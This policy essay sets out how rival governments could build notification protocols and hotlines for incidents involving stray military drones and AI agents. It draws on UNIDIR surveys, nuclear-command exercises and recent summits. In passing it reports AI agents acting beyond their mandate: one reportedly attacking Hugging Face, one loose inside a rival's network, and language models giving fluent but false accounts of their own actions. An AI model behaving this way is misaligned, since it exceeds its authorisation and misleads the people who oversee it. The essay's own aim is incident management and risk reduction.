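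> **Illustration.** 02:42 UTC. One of our unarmed patrol aircraft has left its route and is flying towards your radar on this coast. I have found no order for this, and we do not know the cause. The aircraft is not responding to recall. You may shoot it down, and we will not retaliate. We are bringing back all other aircraft of this type. I will call again at 02:50.

The officer says "I have found no order" because there might be a secret programme he doesn't know about. He also doesn't guess at the cause, so A won't have to withdraw an explanation later, as India did. A message that admits ignorance might worry B, but giving the time of the next call should help, provided that he calls then.

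The permission to shoot is the most valuable line in the message. It lets B protect the radar without wondering what A will do next, while A loses one drone and gives up whatever B learns from the wreck. The permission should cover only that aircraft. For an AI agent in B's network, A can instead list the accounts and internet addresses the agent uses, so that B's technicians can lock it out. Sending that list will hurt A more if the agent was there to spy, because A would be admitting to the spying.

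A also has to stop its own system. It must at least recall or destroy the one drone, but the other drones run the same software and may have the same fault. India shut down its missile systems for a similar reason. Grounding every drone of the type leaves A without patrols for a while, and B can see on radar that the drones have stopped flying. If the system is an agent, A should cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, look for copies running elsewhere, and save the logs before deleting anything.

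The choice of evidence is harder, because a full flight log would show B how A's drones navigate. A could hand over only the commands it sent and the drone's track, which B can compare with its own radar recording. To show that it has not rewritten the log, A could use cryptographic digests, which are also used in digital signatures. Within an hour of the incident, A's software would compute a separate digest for each minute of the log, and A would send B the whole list. If A later handed over ten of those minutes, B could recompute their digests and check them against the list without seeing the rest of the log. A match would prove that nobody had changed those ten minutes since B received the list, though A could have falsified them before then.

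B may want a joint investigation, as Pakistan did. Few armed forces would let a rival inspect their software, but A could agree to answer written questions and to let B's experts watch a test flight. Any explanation the agent or drone produces should carry little weight, since a language model can give a fluent but wrong account of its actions.

A's final report should give the cause, the repair and the date when the drones will fly again. According to Janes (2022), India dismissed the three officers on 23 August, more than five months after the accidental launch. The dismissals showed Pakistan that India had punished people for the mistake, but not whether another missile could go off during maintenance. If the fault was in software, B needs to know what A changed and how the corrected version behaved when A recreated the fault. If A never finds the cause, it should tell B so and keep the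 drones farther from the radar from then on.

### "The AI did it"

Critics can object that such a procedure gives a government a ready excuse. A could deliberately send a drone at the radar, record how B's crews react, and then call B to apologise and blame the software. B's officers would struggle to tell this from a real software fault, and A might try it again.

A can already make this excuse at a press conference, so the channel doesn't create it. The excuse also doesn't free A from responsibility. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in that role, even when they exceed their orders. It would be odd to hold the state less responsible for a machine that those officials launched. Bessent took the same view of OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source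 AI tools, saying the incident was the responsibility of the company's management, "not a bunch of agents".

A government that has promised to keep humans in charge would also be admitting that it had failed to do so. Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed in November on human involvement in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But establishing who is responsible mainly determines who has to apologise and pay, and B's radar crew still has to decide whether the drone is the start of an attack.

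Repeated excuses also become less believable. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A fakes accidents. An honest A would have about one stray drone a year near B's radars, and a dishonest A about four. If the incidents are otherwise alike, B's suspicion at the end of a year with two of them would be 8%. With three it would be 26%, and with four 59%, because each further incident multiplies the odds of faking by four. B can also look at where the drones went. If a genuine fault would take one past something A wanted to photograph one time in ten, three such flights in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand. (These figures are invented too.)

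Requiring repairs discourages A from faking accidents. If A has to ground its drones for two weeks after every incident, four fake accidents a year would mean losing eight weeks of patrols. Calling B promptly and giving it permission to shoot also makes a faked accident less useful, since B might destroy the drone before it collected any information. A loses almost nothing by apologizing the next morning, even if it is lying, so B should give that apology little weight.

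None of this would deter a government that needed the excuse only once, on the first night of a war. It wouldn't care what B believed a year later, and it would be willing to lose a drone if the call kept B's officers busy while it launched its missiles. B should therefore accept the permission to shoot and keep the line open, but watch for missiles as closely as before, as it should after any other notice.

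## Getting rivals to agree on a protocol in advance

A's officer can call B about the stray drone within two minutes because A's leaders approved the wording months earlier. The call still fails if nobody at B's end answers, or if the person who answers thinks the permission to shoot the drone down is a trick. A and B can't solve these problems while the drone is in the air, so they need a protocol in advance, meaning a short written agreement on what they will tell each other and how.

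Governments that wait until a crisis to negotiate a protocol run out of time. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that countries needed each other's help with risks that crossed borders, but that negotiations were too slow during the simulated crisis. Strikes near a nuclear power, which the exercises didn't cover, would leave even less time.

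### What A and B have to settle

The protocol will work better if it specifies a place and a type of activity rather than "AI-enabled operations", because A's own staff may not know which programs in a drone count as AI, and B can't tell from a radar screen whether a drone uses AI. For example, it could cover any uncrewed aircraft within fifty kilometres of an early-warning site, with or without AI. Diplomats raised the lack of a definition of AI at a 2024 workshop held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) reports that others replied that states had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

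The wording of the notices needs more care, because the two sides may define the same term differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) says that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software of command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for watching, planning and directing forces. If A used the narrow definition and B the broad one, A could promise to leave B's nuclear command system alone, then jam B's radar and believe it had kept its promise.

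Rivals also need to agree on what military actions mean. Digi24's *Cum pot SUA și China să evite un conflict militar*, a Romanian summary of a War on the Rocks analysis, describes a closed simulation of a US-Chinese crisis in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a clash between China and the Philippines, hoping to reassure Beijing. The Chinese participants thought the carrier had moved to a position where it could attack and would be harder to hit. Rivals could agree beforehand which movements count as stepping back, such as bombers returning to named bases.

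The protocol also has to list the posts that will answer, with a telephone number and a deputy for each, and should specify what the person on duty may do without asking. Test calls should give that person a task to complete, since American test calls to China got through while sensitive questions produced no result. Once a week, at an hour B doesn't know, A could send a notice of an invented flight, marked as a drill. The response time would be measured until B's radar site, rather than its message centre, read back the time window.

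Twice a year, the two staffs could rehearse a case in which something goes wrong, such as when a drone leaves its strip, a forged notice arrives, or the general who must approve every decision is on a flight. Each side would learn how slowly the other responds. That knowledge is useful but slightly dangerous, so the exercise should use invented forces and leave out real reaction times for weapons.

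### Why a voluntary protocol is easier than a treaty

Lonergan argues that the planned US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them. That is much of their appeal, because a government can join without giving up weapons or admitting inspectors, and the United States can join without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

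Treaties look especially unpromising now. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that the Cold War arms control model can work for three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions. It adds that polarised politics in Western democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could stop governments from negotiating or carrying out a treaty.

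A voluntary protocol is easy to agree on, but nobody can make B answer, and A can stop sending notices whenever it prefers surprise. The protocol also doesn't reduce the number of drones near the radar. In Lonergan's account, though, it can make each side less opaque to the other and help them talk, which may lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation.

Perry World House thinks the speed of AI progress, which people often cite as a reason not to negotiate a protocol, is less of an obstacle than they claim. It argues that armies absorb new technology slowly and that the capabilities an agreement governs would change over years, not months. This argument is reasonable for buying drones and training crews but less convincing for software updates, so A and B should review their rules every year.

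Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from past US-Chinese talks that dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They take the 1998 agreement on maritime safety as their model. It hasn't stopped Chinese ships from risking collisions, but like the 1988 launch agreement, it has lasted partly because it requires little.

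### What the governments say they want

China says publicly that military AI is dangerous. In its 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, it warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance. According to the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, AI "must be kept under human control".

China is wary of giving notice. It has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A similar worry probably applies to notices, since a smaller force relies more on being hard to find, and a rival learns more about it from each date and launch area. Beijing also fears that dependable crisis rules would make American forces bolder near its coast. So it makes sense that Chinese scholars would rather begin with a different subject. An article from CISS,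 a security institute at Tsinghua University, calls misuse of AI by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. China could cooperate on that without revealing anything about its missiles.

At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. A notice protocol shouldn't conflict with this position, because it governs messages and not research. But a standing promise that drones will never pick their own targets near a radar would limit how the Pentagon may use its software, so officials might resist it.

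Washington has also split this work among three departments. The Treasury is negotiating the AI incident channel, the Pentagon is negotiating the memorandum on military crises, and the State Department houses the risk reduction centre, so an urgent message could easily go to the wrong office.

Russia has said little about such measures for AI. Puscas notes that its 2022 paper on autonomous weapons only refers to the role of such measures in regional and global collective security. Russia's conduct is more encouraging. By its own account, it has kept sending missile notices to Washington throughout the war in Ukraine.

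Pakistan wants binding law on autonomous weapons, and argued in a 2023 proposal that confidence-building measures are meaningful only alongside legally binding rules, which they complement but can't replace. India, by contrast, joined Russia and three others in voting against the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in committee in November 2023, saying that the existing talks in Geneva were the right place for the subject. Neither position rules out a notice protocol between the two countries. They already announce missile tests to each other, and could add notices about drones near the border without settling their disagreement about treaties.

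### What diplomats told UNIDIR they would accept

At the UNIDIR workshop, in late May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored ten proposed measures, some in two versions. They gave each version one score for political acceptability and another for likely impact, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). These are the average scores for nine of the sixteen options:

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
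|---|---|---|
| Promise to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks about scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
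| A code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| A UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates liked measures that a state can take alone and disliked new institutions. Puscas suggests that small delegations may lack the people to attend another forum. The option addressing the riskiest uses of AI scored highest for impact but lower for acceptability, perhaps because it could involve a politically binding text. Military talks, which commit participants only to talking, scored well on both.

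The survey is weak evidence for a warning protocol. Nobody scored a hotline or an advance notice, though someone in the discussion suggested a mechanism for signalling unexpected behaviour by an AI system. The report doesn't give the number of voters, so a gap of 0.1 may mean nothing. It also doesn't identify the delegations, so the averages can't show whether any nuclear-armed state would accept a measure. A and B could still treat the results as a tentative reason to start with military talks, then write down what the officers agree on.

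### Exercises on AI in nuclear command

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a study built around a crisis game and sponsored by the US State Department. Players advised a leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. As the rounds went on, AI moved deeper into nuclear command, starting with separate tools and progressing to merged data streams, advice on decisions and finally targeting.

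The players trusted human advisers more than machines. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to see how well it did, but not to act on its output. Some also proposed telling the adversary that the systems were still in development. If the systems were running, that notice would have been false, but tempting to send because the adversary couldn't check it.

Even people supposedly advising the same leader misunderstood each other. Engineers used "explainability" to mean methods for making a model's output understandable, while policymakers often used it to mean that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. So if A told B in a notice that its targeting software was "explainable," it could mislead B without lying.

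The study arranges possible measures on scales by how much effort and international collaboration they require. The communication scale runs from an ambassador's WhatsApp message about an incident, through lines between commanders, to a hotline on which the American president speaks to both his Russian and Chinese counterparts. The researchers did not ask the players to rank the measures, so the scales show only how hard each would be, not which ones the players preferred. The easier measures carry their own risks, as the impersonation of Marco Rubio on a messaging app showed.

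In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives to Washington to discuss four hypothetical scenarios. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes the scenarios, which differ in how much AI is used in nuclear command and what rules govern it. Participants considered how each would affect warning, targeting and advice for leaders. The published material contains questions but no votes or ranking.

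In the two calmer scenarios, governments accept restraint after near misses, including AI errors that almost lead to nuclear use over Ukraine and Taiwan. This sequence is the designers' assumption, not a finding, though Washington and Moscow did set up their hotline after a near miss. A and B would do better to agree on a protocol before one happens.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which people from AI companies looked to officials to use powerful AI tools decisively. The officials replied that the companies were the experts and that the tools were untrustworthy. If the same thing happened in A's operations room, nobody would want to sign the statement of what the drones will do when they lose contact, so the protocol should specify who signs it.

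There has been very little work on this. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on uncrewed and autonomous systems at a Washington research institute. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for such systems that day than in all the time before.

### What the leaders' promises let a notice claim

If the United States notified China before a conventional strike, it could cite the Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 on human control as both countries' policy on nuclear use, but not as a sign that an officer had approved the strike. The statement is vague even about nuclear use. Su and colleagues point out that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight, so a president might satisfy the statement by approving the only option the software displays.

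The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi comes closer to covering an ordinary strike. Bessent described it on television on 20 November, and The Straits Times carried two versions of what he said. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover every target in the depot raid. The second might not cover the raid at all if forty drones don't count as "major", and one person's approval at the start of a month of bombing would satisfy it.

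According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so neither side has a text to hold the other to. If an officer approved a target, a state can say so in its notice with or without the agreement, which at most makes lying about it somewhat more embarrassing.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A written rule could help by requiring each notice to state whether a person had approved every target.

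The third promise came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Quoting the declaration in a notice would not show that the notice is honest, because a deceiver could quote it just as easily. If the dialogue happens, it would be a sensible place to propose a protocol.

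### Whether safety rules make rivals bolder

The most serious objection is that a working protocol encourages the behaviour it is meant to make safe. Vasily Kashin, a China specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, raised it with the Russian news agency Regnum in November 2023, just after Washington and Beijing had agreed to restore military contacts. He said both Chinese and American experts believe the United States wants such channels so that it can watch China's reaction closely, which would let it build up its forces in the Pacific and pull back if things began to get out of hand.

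An article for Brookings distinguishes rules that make AI-powered military crises less likely from preparations that limit the harm once one has begun. A hotline is mostly a preparation, and if it makes a crisis less dangerous, a government may be more willing to risk one.

Whether the extra risk-taking outweighs the benefit depends on how much the protocol reduces the chance of a misreading and how many more operations A flies because of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that A flies 20 operations a year near B's radars and B has a 0.5% chance of misreading each, which makes 0.1 expected misreadings a year. If the protocol cuts the chance to 0.1%, A would have to fly more than 100 operations a year before B was worse off. If it cuts the chance only to 0.4%, 25 operations would cancel the gain. A weak protocol is therefore the most likely to do harm, because A may feel safer without being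 much safer.

Nobody seems to have measured how much bolder such rules make governments, but cutting contacts doesn't reliably make them careful. Regnum itself mentions a Chinese fighter that came within three metres of an American B-52 bomber in the weeks before the 2023 summit, while the military links were still down. Still, the objection has some basis, because Russia used its notifications in Syria to push American-backed forces back.

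One reply is that reassurance is meant to work alongside deterrence. The Toda Peace Institute argues that reassurance should ease a rival's suspicions while the threat of punishment stays in place. B can have a working telephone line without giving up its air defences or its right to protest. This is a better answer to the fear that B would look weak than to the fear that A would take advantage.

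The protocol's wording can address some of the remaining problems. It should say that A is not requesting permission by sending a notice and B is not granting it by receiving one, so that A can't later describe B's acknowledgement as consent. It could also require talks if A sends more than an agreed number of notices in a month about operations near the radars. China would probably want a sentence saying that nothing in the protocol recognises a right to operate near its coast, and the United States would want one saying that nothing in it limits that right. The protocol can include both sentences, since neither changes what the duty officers do.

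### How an outsider could judge a protocol

A signing ceremony proves very little. An outsider who wants to know whether a protocol works can check whether the two sides have rehearsed it, whether they answer within a stated time, and whether they have used it in a real incident. Existing lines do unevenly on this test:

| Line | Rehearsed | Answered within a stated time | Used in a real incident |
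|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian risk reduction centres | Staff test the link every two hours | No public limit for unusual messages | Yes, in 2001, 2016 and 2024 |
| US-Russian line over Syria | Many calls a day | No public limit; 27 minutes lost in 2016 | Yes, often |
| US-Chinese defence link | Test calls and greetings | 48 hours or more | Worked in 2020; China refused a call in 2023 |
| India-Pakistan military operations line | Regular contact | No public limit; India took hours in May 2025 | Yes in 2025, but not for the stray missile in 2022 |
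| US-Chinese AI incident channel | No drill known | No limit published | None known |

The middle column is the weakest because none of the five has a published time limit short enough for the depot raid, let alone for a drone ten minutes from a radar. Governments may have agreed on shorter limits in secret, but a side that misses a secret limit faces no public embarrassment.

A good record also takes time to build. If B's radar site reads back each of 20 drill notices within fifteen minutes, an outsider can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above 86%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95% takes 59 successes in a row, or nearly fourteen months of weekly drills. A and B could publish the number of drills and the share answered in time without revealing any of the messages.

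Drills can't replace the evidence in the last column, as the American test calls to China showed. An empty box in that column doesn't prove that a line is useless, because the two sides may have had no incident or may have settled one quietly. An outsider should ask what happened the last time one side had something unpleasant to say, and how long the other took to answer.
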